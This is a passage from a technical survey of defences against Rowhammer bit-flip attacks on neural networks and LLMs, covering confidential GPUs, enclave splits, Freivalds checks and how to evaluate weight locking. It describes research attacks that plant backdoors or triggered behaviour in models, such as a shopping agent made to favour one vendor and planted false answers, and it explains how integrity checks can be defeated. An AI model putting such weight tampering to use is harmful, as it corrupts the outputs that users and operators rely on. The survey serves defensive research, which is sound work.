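These percentages compare a CPU with itself, and a GPU is much faster at serving many requests together. But for small batches, Chrapek and colleagues found that renting a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as renting a CPU enclave. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch of 128 requests. Intel provided hardware and some of the funding for the study.

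Measured slowdowns on confidential GPUs range from almost none to more than a third. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested one H100, a data-centre GPU, at a cloud provider. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 for the company Confidential.ai, using the same machine and changing only whether confidential mode was on.

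| Hardware | Model | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Mistral 7B | 15.0% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | under 1% in most tests | Asad and Grunseid |
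| Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang, Waqas and Smith themselves report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed. Their figures are the right ones for planning capacity, since they measure how much extra hardware would make up for the loss. The average wait for the first token rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen.

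Most of the variation on the B200 comes from software. The GPU calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode, but each command the CPU sends to it takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid found that vLLM, a common serving program, sent about 185 commands for each generation step, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds per step. In a synthetic test, recording all of a step's commands and submitting them together reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. The standard software behind the 34–39% loss also had to wait for each new token to travel back to the CPU through the encrypted connection. A patch let the GPU keep working during that wait.

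Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that software cannot remove. The slowdown was largest for long prompts with short answers, reaching about 14% in one test on eight GPUs. An operator should therefore measure it with typical requests before buying extra hardware.

None of these studies tested whether a confidential GPU detects a flipped bit in its own memory. Chrapek and colleagues say that the H100 does not encrypt its memory and that the next generation does. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights in B200 memory as encrypted and integrity-protected, but they assumed this guarantee without auditing it. Confidential mode has acceptable overhead, but it remains unproven as a defence against Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory.

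### The critical weights inside

In the second design, the enclave holds the critical weights and an ordinary GPU holds the rest. For a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, this splits the matrix into *W* = *W*_out + *W*_in, where *W*_in contains the weights in the enclave, *W*_out contains those on the GPU, and each has zeros in place of the other's weights. The calculation goes as follows.

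1. The GPU sends *x* to the enclave and computes *W*_out*x*.
2. The enclave computes *W*_in*x* with its own weights.
3. The GPU sends its result to the enclave, which adds the two.
4. The enclave returns the sum to the GPU, which continues with the next step.

A matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) maps the input (1, 2) to (4, 6). If the 2 in the matrix is the critical weight, the GPU keeps the rows (0, 1) and (0, 3) and computes (2, 6). The enclave computes 2 × 1 = 2 and adds it to the first output to get (4, 6).

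Now suppose the sign bit of the 3 flips on the GPU, turning it into −125. The GPU returns (2, −250), the enclave adds its 2, and the layer outputs (4, −250). The enclave calculates its own share correctly but cannot detect the error in the GPU's share. A flip in an earlier layer has a similar effect, because the enclave then multiplies intact weights by a damaged input.

An attacker can still flip the sign bit of the zero that the GPU stores in place of the critical weight, which turns it into −128. The GPU then returns (−126, 6), and after the enclave adds 2, the layer outputs (−124, 6). Flipping the sign bit of the original 2 in an undivided model would turn it into −126 and produce the same output. Moving a single INT8 weight into the enclave therefore gives no protection against a sign flip at its position if the GPU still multiplies by the value stored there.

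In FP16, moving a weight into the enclave and leaving a zero in ordinary memory reduces the damage a bit flip can do. Zero's exponent bits are all 0, so flipping the top one produces 2, whereas the same flip turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

Splitting off scattered weights is also slow. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the top 1% is about 168,000 weights, or about 41 per row and per column if they are randomly distributed. The enclave therefore needs nearly the whole input and contributes to nearly every output, although it does only 1% of the multiplications. The GPU saves no work, because it still multiplies the full matrix, with zeros in place of the weights that were moved. If the critical weights are spread over the whole model, this happens at every matrix.

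A typical language model with 32 layers would need about 128 round trips to the enclave per token, because each layer has about four points where a matrix, or a group of matrices with the same input, needs the enclave's contribution. On a B200 in confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid measured 0.13 GB per second for 4 KB transfers, or about 32 microseconds each way. At that speed, the round trips would add about 8 milliseconds per token, which is 40% more time for a model that would otherwise generate 50 tokens per second. Transfers to an ordinary GPU should be faster because the connection isn't encrypted, but the GPU would still have to wait for the enclave 128 times per token.

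Moving whole tensors (complete matrices or other sets of weights) into the enclave avoids most of these problems. The GPU stores no zeros in their place that could be flipped, and the enclave performs one complete step of the calculation. For example, the second-layer matrix that contained many of Llama 3.1 8B's critical bits has about 59 million weights, which take up 59 MB in INT8. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory bandwidth of a modern server processor as up to 500 GB per second, so reading the matrix once takes about 0.1 milliseconds. With a single round trip per token, generation would slow by around 1%.

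Long prompts are harder, because the CPU has to process every token through that matrix. For 6,000 tokens, this takes about 700 billion operations. At the 1.2 trillion operations per second that Chen and colleagues give for such processors, the user would wait more than half a second longer for the first word. Intel's built-in matrix accelerator would shorten the wait.

This design suits small tensors that are known to be fragile, such as biases, normalisation values and the final layer of an image classifier. It doesn't protect the weights left outside the enclave, so its value depends on whether an attacker can find other targets among them.

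### Schemes designed for secrecy

Researchers have published many ways to split a model between an enclave and a GPU, mostly to stop people from copying the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of defences for phones and other small devices, lists model stealing as the threat several of these schemes address. None of the published schemes appears to choose which parts of the model to put in the enclave based on how much damage a bit flip in them would do.

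*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) protects a private model that its owner fine-tuned from a public one. It scores each tensor by multiplying two factors. The first is the average, over the tensor's weights, of the gradient times the latest training update, which estimates how much the tensor contributed to learning the task. The second is 1 − cos(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* describe which parts of an input the private and public models rely on, respectively. If both rely on the same parts, the cosine is 1 and the score is zero.

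They then simulate a thief who copies the unprotected tensors, takes the rest from the public model and trains the result on a few of the private model's answers. They protect more tensors until the stolen copy is hardly more accurate than one made with every tensor hidden, for example within one percentage point. On average, the protected model ran 5.85 times as fast as it did under schemes that shield every layer.

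This ranking makes sense against a thief, who has no reason to steal what is already public. It could be backwards for bit flips, because the tensors it leaves outside the enclave include those that have changed least from the public model. An attacker can compute damaging flips on the public version and use them on the private one. Sun and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. They assume in their threat model that the system already detects any faults injected into the weights.

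Other schemes leave all the large matrices on the GPU in disguised form. In SOTER, as *SpliTEE* (2026) describes it, the enclave multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number *c* and later divides the GPU's result by *c*. If a flip changes a disguised weight by Δ, the result after division is still wrong by Δ/*c* times the input on that channel. Schemes that shuffle rows and columns hide only which weight the error affects and don't change its size.

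Disguising the weights, like encrypting memory, hinders an attacker who wants to plant one false answer but does little to stop one who only wants to ruin an unquantised model. The disguise can also fail. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents a way to break ArrowCloak, a recent disguising scheme for language models.

Some of these schemes do include an integrity check. SOTER and a similar scheme, TSQP, mix test inputs with known answers into the work they send to the GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) warns that these checks have a critical weakness because they save time by reusing a fixed set of precomputed secrets. The weakness matters most if the attacker controls the GPU's software and can learn to recognise the tests, since a flipped weight applies to test inputs and real inputs alike.

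### Only the verifier inside

The third design leaves all the weights on the GPU and keeps only the data used to check them in the enclave. For an 8 GB model, that data could be 256 KB of hashes, 1 GB of SEC-DED check bits or a full clean copy.

Moving the hashes into the enclave is easy, but the enclave then has to read the weights to check them. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large encrypted copies between CPU and GPU, so reading 8 GB takes about 0.8 seconds, plus the time for hashing. The GPU could instead compute the hashes and send only the results. This is enough to detect Rowhammer flips in the weights, but an attacker who has taken over the GPU's software could hash an undamaged copy and run the damaged one.

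Keeping the secret key of an embedded code such as SANAI in the enclave creates the same traffic, because the decoder must also run there and needs access to both the protected weights and the layers that hold their check bits. This prevents an attacker from reading the key in ordinary memory, but the key shouldn't be the only defence, since Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that it gives a cryptographic guarantee.

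If the enclave has room, a clean copy of the weights is the most useful thing to keep there, because it can repair any number of errors. Modern server enclaves can hold a second copy of most models, but client SGX can't. On the B200, sending a 1 MB block takes about 0.14 milliseconds.

### Freivalds' check

The enclave can check the results of multiplying by the weights instead of reading the weights themselves. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in 1977, and *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applied it to neural networks.

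Before deployment, the enclave chooses a list of secret random numbers *r*, one for each output of the layer. It computes *r*·*W* from a trusted copy of the weights and stores the result. In service, the GPU receives an input *x* and returns an output *y*, which should equal *Wx*. The enclave tests whether

*r*·*y* = (*r*·*W*)·*x*.

For the matrix *W* above, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the secret *r* = (3, 5), the enclave has stored *r*·*W* = (3×2 + 5×0, 3×1 + 5×3) = (6, 18). Given the input *x* = (1, 2), the GPU returns *y* = (4, 6). Then *r*·*y* = 3×4 + 5×6 = 42 and (*r*·*W*)·*x* = 6×1 + 18×2 = 42, so the check passes.

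If a sign-bit flip turns the 2 into −126, the GPU returns (−124, 6). The left side becomes 3×(−124) + 5×6 = −342, while the right side is still 42, so the enclave detects the error.

For a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 INT8 weights, the enclave stores 4,096 four-byte numbers, about 16 KB, instead of 16.8 MB of weights. It can use the same *r* for every layer of that size. The check takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the layer itself. An 8 GB model made of such matrices would need about 8 MB of check data, which fits easily even in client SGX. There is little reason to restrict the check to the critical weights, since it covers every weight in the matrix with about a thousandth of the storage.

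If the GPU's result is wrong by *e*, so that *y* = *Wx* + *e*, the two sides of the check differ by *r*·*e*, and the enclave misses the error only if this is zero. For any output *i* where *e*ᵢ isn't zero, once the other entries of *r* are fixed, at most one value of *r*ᵢ makes *r*·*e* zero. If the enclave drew *r*ᵢ at random from |*S*| possible values, the chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/|*S*|, and *k* independent checks reduce this bound to 1/|*S*|^*k*.

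Tramèr and Boneh draw each entry of *r* from about a million values and check twice, so a wrong result has about a one in a trillion chance of passing. The check is even stronger for a single flipped weight. The flip changes only one output, so the check misses it only if the matching entry of *r* is zero, and the enclave can prevent that by never choosing zero.

*r* must stay secret because anyone who knows it can construct errors that cancel out. With *r* = (3, 5), the false result (9, 3) passes, since 3×9 + 5×3 is also 42. Producing such an error with Rowhammer would be very hard, but it is easy for someone who controls the GPU's software. Using the same *r* for *n* checks raises the bound on the error probability by a factor of up to *n*, but every failed attempt raises an alarm, so an attacker can't make many.

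The enclave must also use exactly the result it has checked, because an attacker could otherwise change the result between the check and its use. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) specifies the order of steps: freeze the GPU's result, draw new secret numbers, run the check, and continue only with the frozen data. Drawing new numbers each time means multiplying them by the whole matrix again, which Slalom avoids by storing *r*·*W* in advance. All the speed tests in the 2026 paper ran with the check off, so its practical overhead is unknown.

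Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom with a desktop processor and an ordinary GPU. For VGG16, an image classifier, storing the precomputed products in place of the weights cut memory use from 550 MB to 36 MB. The network ran about 20 times as fast as it did entirely inside the enclave, and ResNet models ran 6.6 to 14.4 times as fast. But the GPU without protection was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so an unprotected model still ran at least 2.5 times as fast as the best Slalom result. The older SGX hardware they used had only 128 MB of protected memory, which made the comparison with the enclave unusually favourable to Slalom.

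Freivalds' check works only for linear operations, such as matrix multiplication and convolution. In Slalom, the enclave computes everything else, which took about 1.5% of the time in VGG16. The enclave can also hold the biases and normalisation values, since they take up little space. In a language model, it can easily check the table that converts tokens into numbers. It stores one number per token, the product of *r* with that token's row, and compares it each time the GPU looks up the row.

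### Checking language models

This design suits language models poorly because so much data has to reach the enclave. If an 8 GB model consists of about 480 matrices of the size above, and the GPU sends one byte per input and four per output, it sends roughly 10 MB for each token. Chen and colleagues measured about 15 GB per second between their GPU and the memory it shares with the enclave, so each token's transfer takes about 0.65 milliseconds. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, the GPU would send almost 60 GB, which would take nearly four seconds.

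An operator worried only about flipped weights could check far fewer tokens, because a flipped weight stays flipped and every token of the prompt passes through it. Checking 60 randomly chosen tokens out of 6,000 would cut the traffic to 0.6 GB and still detect most harmful flips, though it could miss a flip on a channel that is active for only a few tokens. Sampling also relies on the GPU doing the remaining calculations correctly, so it doesn't work against an attacker who controls the GPU.

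*VeriAttn*, Chen and colleagues' system, does not rely on that assumption about the GPU. It focuses on *attention*, the step in which the model uses earlier tokens to process each token. Attention multiplies intermediate values by one another, so the enclave has no fixed matrix to process before deployment. Instead, it updates its precomputed product as each token arrives.

The values in attention are floating-point numbers, and an honest GPU's rounding can differ slightly from the enclave's. VeriAttn therefore draws *r* from a normal distribution and accepts any difference up to a tolerance *ε*, which Chen and colleagues set by measuring honest runs. If the error in the worst row has size *σ*, it passes one check with a probability of at most

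2Φ(*ε*/*σ*) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error ten times as large as the tolerance has about an 8% chance of passing once, and about a 3 in a million chance of passing five independent checks. Errors below the tolerance usually pass. These include most flips in the low mantissa bits, which do little harm, but also a subtle attack designed to stay under the limit.

For the same reason, INT8 layers are easier to verify than floating-point ones, provided the GPU returns the exact integer sums before scaling and rounding them. In floating-point layers, the enclave also has to handle not-a-number (NaN) values correctly. Any ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a program that rejects a result only when the difference is greater than *ε* would accept NaN. The program should instead accept a result only when the difference is at most *ε*.

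Attention also includes an exponential function, which Freivalds' check cannot cover. Chen and colleagues use the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If the GPU claims that *y*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) for each score *s*ᵢ, the enclave picks secret whole numbers *a*ᵢ and tests whether

log(∏ *y*ᵢ^*a*ᵢ) = Σ *a*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,

again within a tolerance. This takes one logarithm per row instead of one exponential per entry. *SpliTEE* mentions another system, TwinShield, which also moves attention to the GPU and verifies the results.

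Checking attention reveals damage that checking the weights would miss. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* lists CacheTrap, an attack that uses Rowhammer to flip one bit in a GPU's KV cache. In VeriAttn, the enclave keeps a complete copy of this cache, so a harmful flip in the GPU's copy would produce a mismatch.

Chen and colleagues compared VeriAttn with running the whole model in the CPU enclave and with splitting the work as Slalom does. They tested four models of 3 to 14 billion weights, using an H20 GPU and a TDX virtual machine.

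| Task | Speedup over whole model in CPU enclave | Speedup over Slalom-style split |
|---|---|---|
| First token after a 6,000-token prompt | 3.14–5.19 times | 2.60–3.38 times |
| Each token of a 10,000-token answer | 2.21–3.15 times | 3.86–5.42 times |

For long answers, the Slalom-style split was slower than running without the GPU, because moving data between the enclave and the GPU took more time than the GPU saved. The figures do not show how much slower VeriAttn is than an unprotected GPU. If an operator can get a confidential GPU, running the whole model on it is simpler and probably faster. A split design makes more sense on machines with ordinary GPUs, or as a way to check a GPU whose memory protection is uncertain.

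Cryptographic proofs could replace the enclave, so customers would no longer have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, but they are still far too slow for routine use. Chen and colleagues found that zkLLM, a proof system for language models, took about a hundred times as long as VeriAttn. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites a proving time 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt, for what it calls the most efficient system known.

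A failed Freivalds check identifies which matrix gave the wrong result, but not which weight is damaged. The enclave can send the GPU a clean copy of that matrix and have it repeat the multiplication. For a 16.8 MB matrix, this takes one or two milliseconds. The clean copy can be stored on an ordinary disk as long as the enclave holds its hash. If the check fails again, the GPU may have calculated incorrectly, or the same weak memory cell may have flipped again. The operator should then load the model into a different part of memory or onto another card.

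## Testing whether locking the top-ranked weights stops an attack

A ranking scores each weight in the undefended model, so it cannot show whether an attacker could reach the same goal through the unprotected weights. To find out, a defender has to attack the model again with the top-ranked weights locked and count how many bit flips the attack now takes.

### Why replaying the old flips proves little

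Replaying an attack after locking the bits it flipped does not show whether the model is protected. If an evaluator attacks the undefended model, locks the flipped bits, and applies the same flips again, the attack will fail however many other vulnerable bits the model has, because every flip hits a locked bit.

*DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) proposes a change to memory chips that moves selected rows to new places before Rowhammer can flip bits in them. In one comparison, 20 flips cut the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-20 from 91.71% to 10.90%. With DNN-Defender, accuracy was still 91.71% after 1,150 attempted flips. But the defence protected 1,150 bits in that test, apparently the same ones the attacker tried to flip, so accuracy could not have fallen. Zhou and colleagues also ran a fairer test in which the attacker searched again for bits to flip.

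A test of SEC-DED can go wrong in the same way. Almalky and colleagues list FlipLLM (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to pick bits, among the attacks that need the victim's weights, gradients and data. SEC-DED is designed to correct one flipped bit per codeword, so if a defender uses it to protect the bits that FlipLLM picks, it will repair all of those flips as long as no two share a codeword. The test would therefore confirm only that the code runs correctly, and would not reveal which bits FlipLLM would pick next.

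Replaying old flips is misleading even when the locked set covers only some of them. In a progressive bit search, later flips build on earlier ones, so blocking the earlier ones can leave the later ones doing little harm, even though a new search would have found more damaging flips. A replay can therefore show that a defence fails, but not that it works. For example, replayed flips still cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet to 1.5% when SANAI protected 10% of its weights.

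### How to run the test

1. Define the attacker's aim as a measurable result, such as accuracy no better than guessing, one particular false answer, or a given rate of harmful replies.
2. Decide which numbers the attacker can flip, including those that a quantised model keeps at high precision, and set a maximum number of flips.
3. Search the undefended model and record how many flips the aim takes. Repeat this with different data and more than one search method, and keep the lowest number.
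4. Lock a set of weights or bits chosen by the defender's own ranking, without looking at the attacker's results.
5. Start again from the undamaged model and search with the locked set excluded.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with sets that grow tenfold each time, up to the largest share of the model that the defender could afford to protect.
7. Plot the number of flips needed, and the success rate at a fixed number of flips, against the number of bits locked. Add a line for randomly chosen sets of the same size to show how much the ranking contributes.

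A test has to specify the attacker's aim because the number of flips needed depends strongly on it. Guo and colleagues attacked the output layer of Qwen3-8B, an LLM with eight billion weights. They needed one flip to make it name William Henry Harrison as the first US president, but eight to make it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese name with no connection to the question. Making the model give unrelated false answers to two questions took 32 flips. A defender who tested only far-fetched answers would overestimate how many flips an attacker needs to produce a plausible one.

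The measured number of flips is an upper limit on what an attack needs, since a better search might find a smaller set. Guo and colleagues also attacked the LLM DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They needed 9 flips when searching the whole model, 36 when searching only its last quarter, and 7 when searching only its output layer. The last quarter presumably includes the output layer, so 7 flips should have been enough there too. The search missed them because it commits to the most promising flip at each step, which can lead to a larger total. A rise in the count after locking may therefore reflect a poor search instead of real protection, which is another reason to repeat each test.

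Guo and colleagues needed about 500 seconds per flip to search all of Qwen3-8B on a server with two A100 GPUs. At that speed, a search that reaches a 50-flip limit takes about seven hours. Testing six set sizes with five repeats each could take almost nine days. A defender can shorten this by running the searches in parallel on several machines.

The test also assumes the lock never fails, which is more realistic for an enclave that checks memory integrity than for an error-correcting code. GPUThor got past SEC-DED, one such code, on a graphics card by placing several flips in one codeword. If the lock is a code, the defender should run a separate test in which the attacker tries to put more flips in a codeword than the code can handle.

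### Locking the bits that Flip-Agent chose

*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* presents the Flip-Agent attack and tests it against an unusually well-informed defender. In the main attack, an LLM shopping agent recommends the attacker's preferred vendor whenever the user's request contains an ordinary word such as "sneakers", and otherwise behaves normally.

Flip-Agent searches for bit flips that make the chosen recommendation more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output on other requests. It uses 25 sample requests with the trigger word and 25 without. The researchers tested six LLMs with 8-bit weights on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a limit of 50 flips. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 92.6% to 99.2% of requests with the trigger. On other requests, the agent gave its original answer 90% to 100% of the time.

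The researchers then assumed a defender who knows exactly which bits Flip-Agent selects and can lock them. No real defender would have this information. The table gives the attack success rate with 0, 50, 75 and 100 of these bits locked.

| Model | None locked | 50 locked | 75 locked | 100 locked | Total fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 3.5 |
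| AgentLM-7B | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 95.2% | 4.0 |
| AgentLM-13B | 94.4% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 96.5% | 96.2% | 95.0% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 90.5% | 2.1 |

The attacker must have searched again after the bits were locked, although the paper does not describe a second search. The attacker had only 50 flips, so replaying them against 50 locked bits would have left the model unchanged. Instead, the attacker found other bits that worked almost as well, even with 100 bits locked.

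Results varied by up to 5% between runs, about as much as the largest drop in the table. But attack success fell at every step on all six models, so locking probably had a real but small effect.

The 50-flip budget may have hidden some of the benefit of locking. On the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, success levelled off at around 40 flips, about ten below the budget. If locking raised the number of flips needed from 40 to 50, the success rate at 50 flips would hardly change. A plot of the number of flips needed to reach 90% success would have shown the increase. The researchers also tested the defence only against attacks triggered by the user's request. When the trigger appeared at a later stage of the agent's work, undefended success was only 22.2% to 94.4%, so locking might have made more difference there.

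The locked sets were also extremely small. A model with eight billion 8-bit weights has 64 billion bits, so locking 100 bits protects one in 640 million. Locking the top 1% of the weights would protect 6.4 million times as many bits. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker does not depend on one short list of bits, but it is little guide to what locking 1% of a model would achieve. It also does not show a point beyond which locking more bits stops helping. Average attack success fell by 1.0 point with the first 50 bits locked, another 0.9 with the next 25 and another 1.5 with the last 25.

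When the researchers removed Flip-Agent's search strategy and picked bits by gradient size alone, the attack's success rate on the undefended models was only 5.6% to 29.6%. A defender who ran only this weaker search might have concluded that the models needed no protection.

### How quickly the damage falls off

Locking helps a lot if the most damaging bits are much more damaging than the rest, and very little if many bits are almost equally damaging. The following calculation illustrates the difference using hypothetical values and assumes that the damage from separate flips adds up.

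Suppose an attacker ranks all bits by the damage done by flipping them and flips the top 50. The defender then locks the top 100, so the attacker has to use ranks 101 to 150. If the damage from the *i*-th ranked bit is proportional to *i*^(−0.1), a very flat curve, the new 50 flips do about 83% as much damage as the original 50. If it is proportional to 1/*i*, a steep curve, they do only about 9% as much.

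| Top-ranked bits locked | Flat curve: damage from next 50 | Flat curve: flips to match original damage | Steep curve: damage from next 50 | Steep curve: flips to match original damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 100 | 83% | 61 | 9% | about 8,900 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 75 | 1.1% | about 89,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 34% | 149 | 0.001% | about 89 million |

Locking a million bits only triples the attacker's work on the flat curve, while locking 100 bits on the steep curve would make the attack infeasible with Rowhammer.

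Flip-Agent's results look more like the flat curve, on which 40 flips do about 82% of the damage of 50. On Llama 3.1 8B, Flip-Agent was already close to its maximum success rate at around 40 flips, so losing 17% of the damage would barely lower that rate, which is roughly what happened. On the steep curve, the remaining bits together would have done less damage than the single most damaging bit, and the success rate should have fallen sharply.

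In single-flip tests by Wang and colleagues, the number of bits that could do severe damage on their own differed between models. On Mistral 7B, 62 of the 64 bits chosen by AttentionBreaker each cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions by at least half. A defender who locked 61 of those 62 would still leave the attacker one bit that could do this much damage. On Gemma 2 2B, none of AttentionBreaker's bits did this, and progressive bit search found only three that did. Locking those three might substantially improve protection, unless other bits that no ranking picked are just as harmful.

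On Llama 2 7B, 63 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits lowered accuracy by between 10% and 50% of its original value, and one lowered it further. Llama 2 started at only 47.1%, and guessing would score 25%, so a fall of more than half would mean doing worse than chance. This makes the result look milder than the one for Mistral. A defender who counts damaging bits should compare accuracy with the chance level as well as the original score.

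Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's greater resistance may come partly from differences in extreme activations. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit Liu and Chen's results with rotation. If a model has many equally damaging bits, rotation might protect it more than locking additional bits would.

### Other tests with a new search

Three other research teams locked part of a model and let the attacker search again. Their results are more favourable to locking than Flip-Agent's, although the attackers differed in strength.

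| Source | Model | What they locked | Effect on the flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | VGG-11, image classifier | 8,000 bits instead of 2,000 | about 6 times as many |
| Almalky and colleagues | Mistral 7B | weights found in earlier rounds | more in each round |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, INT8 | output layer | 17 instead of 3 |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, BF16 | output layer | 5 instead of 4 |

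Zhou and colleagues chose the bits to lock by attacking the model repeatedly. In each round, they ran progressive bit search until accuracy fell close to guessing, recorded the flipped bits, restored them, and started again with all previously recorded bits excluded. This works better than ranking the bits once, because each round finds the substitutes that an attacker would target after the previous lock. The defender can enlarge the locked set by running more rounds, as resources allow.

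The attacker in this test knew of the defence and kept searching after its attempts on the locked bits failed. Zhou and colleagues counted only the additional flips outside the locked set. With 24,000 bits locked, these flips did no more damage to VGG-11 than random ones. On the steep curve in the illustration, an attacker would need about four times as many flips if four times as many bits were locked, so a sixfold increase suggests that this classifier's curve is even steeper.

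Zhou and colleagues describe the 24,000 bits as about 4% of the model, which is probably far too high. A standard VGG-11 for CIFAR-10 images has around nine million weights, or 74 million bits, so 24,000 would be about 0.03%. If so, locking a tiny share of this classifier was enough. But the classifier is much smaller than an LLM, and the attacker was only trying to wreck its accuracy.

The protection also has a capacity limit, because the memory has to move every protected row before Rowhammer can flip a bit in it. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it could handle about 28,000 attacked bits if a flip takes at least 4,000 row activations, but only 14,000 if it takes 2,000. The second limit is too low to protect 24,000 bits in separate rows. These figures come from simulations. Operators cannot add this mechanism to memory they already own.

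Almalky and colleagues ran three rounds of searches for vulnerable weights on Mistral 7B. They locked nothing in the first round, and in each later round they locked the weights found in all previous rounds. The number of bit flips needed rose each time. However, their method searches only one layer, so as that layer's best weights were locked, the attacker had to accept worse ones instead of moving to another layer.

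Their ranking may also be weak for this model. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a slightly older version of Mistral 7B, only one of its top 64 bits halved accuracy, compared with 62 of AttentionBreaker's. The rising count therefore shows that the method was running out of good candidates, but an attacker with a better ranking might have had many left.

Guo and colleagues locked the output layer of Qwen3-8B, which holds about 8% of the weights, and searched the rest of the model for flips that would plant false answers to two questions. They had expected this layer to be the natural target because it directly determines which word the model produces next. The lock had a clear effect in INT8 but hardly any in BF16, where the attack needed only one more flip. Flips in other layers could evidently produce the same false answers.

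The opposite test gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues locked everything except the output layer, which left 92% of the weights protected, but the attack needed four flips in INT8 and three in BF16, about the same as with no lock. In this model, the attacker could therefore succeed by flipping bits in either the output layer alone or the rest of the model alone.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

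An older experiment shows how much a test's results can change when the attacker accounts for the defence. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, planted a backdoor in ResNet-32, an image classifier. With 95 bit flips, the model assigned the attacker's chosen label to 91.46% of images containing a small trigger pattern.

They then applied *weight reconstruction*, a recovery method that spreads the effect of a changed weight over other weights to reduce its influence. Attack success fell by almost two-thirds, to 32.89%, and accuracy on ordinary images was 91.02%. But when the attacker searched for flips on a model that already had the defence, success rose to 94.04%, slightly more than without any defence. Accuracy on ordinary images was then slightly lower, at 89.51%, compared with 91.77% after the original attack.

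The same error is possible in a test of locking, even though weight reconstruction does not lock any weights. The 32.89% figure is for an attacker who prepared for a different model from the one in service. A defender should report the 94.04% result, or both results.

Tol and colleagues also show how an attacker can adapt to limits set by the hardware. In the memory they profiled most closely, each 4 KB page had an average of 34 weak cells among its 32,768 bits. They estimate that an attacker who has profiled 128 MB can almost always find a page with a weak cell at one chosen position. The chance falls to 3% for two chosen positions in the same page and to 0.003% for three. The attacker can therefore flip only about one chosen bit per page, as if the other bits were locked.

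This limit defeated TBT, an earlier backdoor attack that did not account for it. On ResNet-20, TBT selected 44 bits to flip and succeeded 95.4% of the time in simulation. All 44 were in the last layer, which fits into a single page, so Tol and colleagues could flip only one of them on real memory, and success fell to 4.7%. They then designed a search that spreads the flips over the whole network, with at most one per page. Although nearly all of TBT's targets were unavailable, the new search found enough others to succeed 92.7% of the time with ten flips on the same memory.

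The constraint made larger networks harder to attack. On ResNet-50, the new method used 1,475 flips, compared with 543 for TBT in simulation. But on real memory, TBT's success rate was 0.1%, compared with 96.2% for the new method.

The same reasoning applies to schemes that guard only the most sensitive layers. Tol and colleagues argue that these schemes would not detect their attack, because it can use weights in any layer. Extending one of these schemes to all of ResNet-34 is not practical, since they estimate that it would add about 375 MB of storage and 834 seconds of running time.

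### What locking still buys

*Aegis* (2023), which presents a defence for image classifiers, points out that an attacker can in theory always flip more bits. The realistic goal is to require so many flips that an attack becomes impractical. How much each additional required flip hinders the attacker depends on how they flip bits and what other defences are in place.

On newer DDR4 memory, Tol and colleagues needed about 0.4 seconds per flip once they had prepared the memory. Locking the output layer of Qwen3-8B in INT8 raised the number of flips from 3 to 17, which at that rate lengthens the final step from 1.2 seconds to 6.8. Neither this delay on its own nor the longer search for flips is much of an obstacle, since the attacker can search in advance on a copy of the model. At 500 seconds per flip, finding 17 flips takes less than two and a half hours.

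The delay becomes useful when software also checks and repairs the weights. With 0.4 seconds between flips, an attack with three flips takes 0.8 seconds from the first to the last, while one with 17 takes 6.4 seconds. A check every five seconds would interrupt the shorter attack only about one time in six, but it would always interrupt the longer one. Locking can therefore make it safe to check less often.

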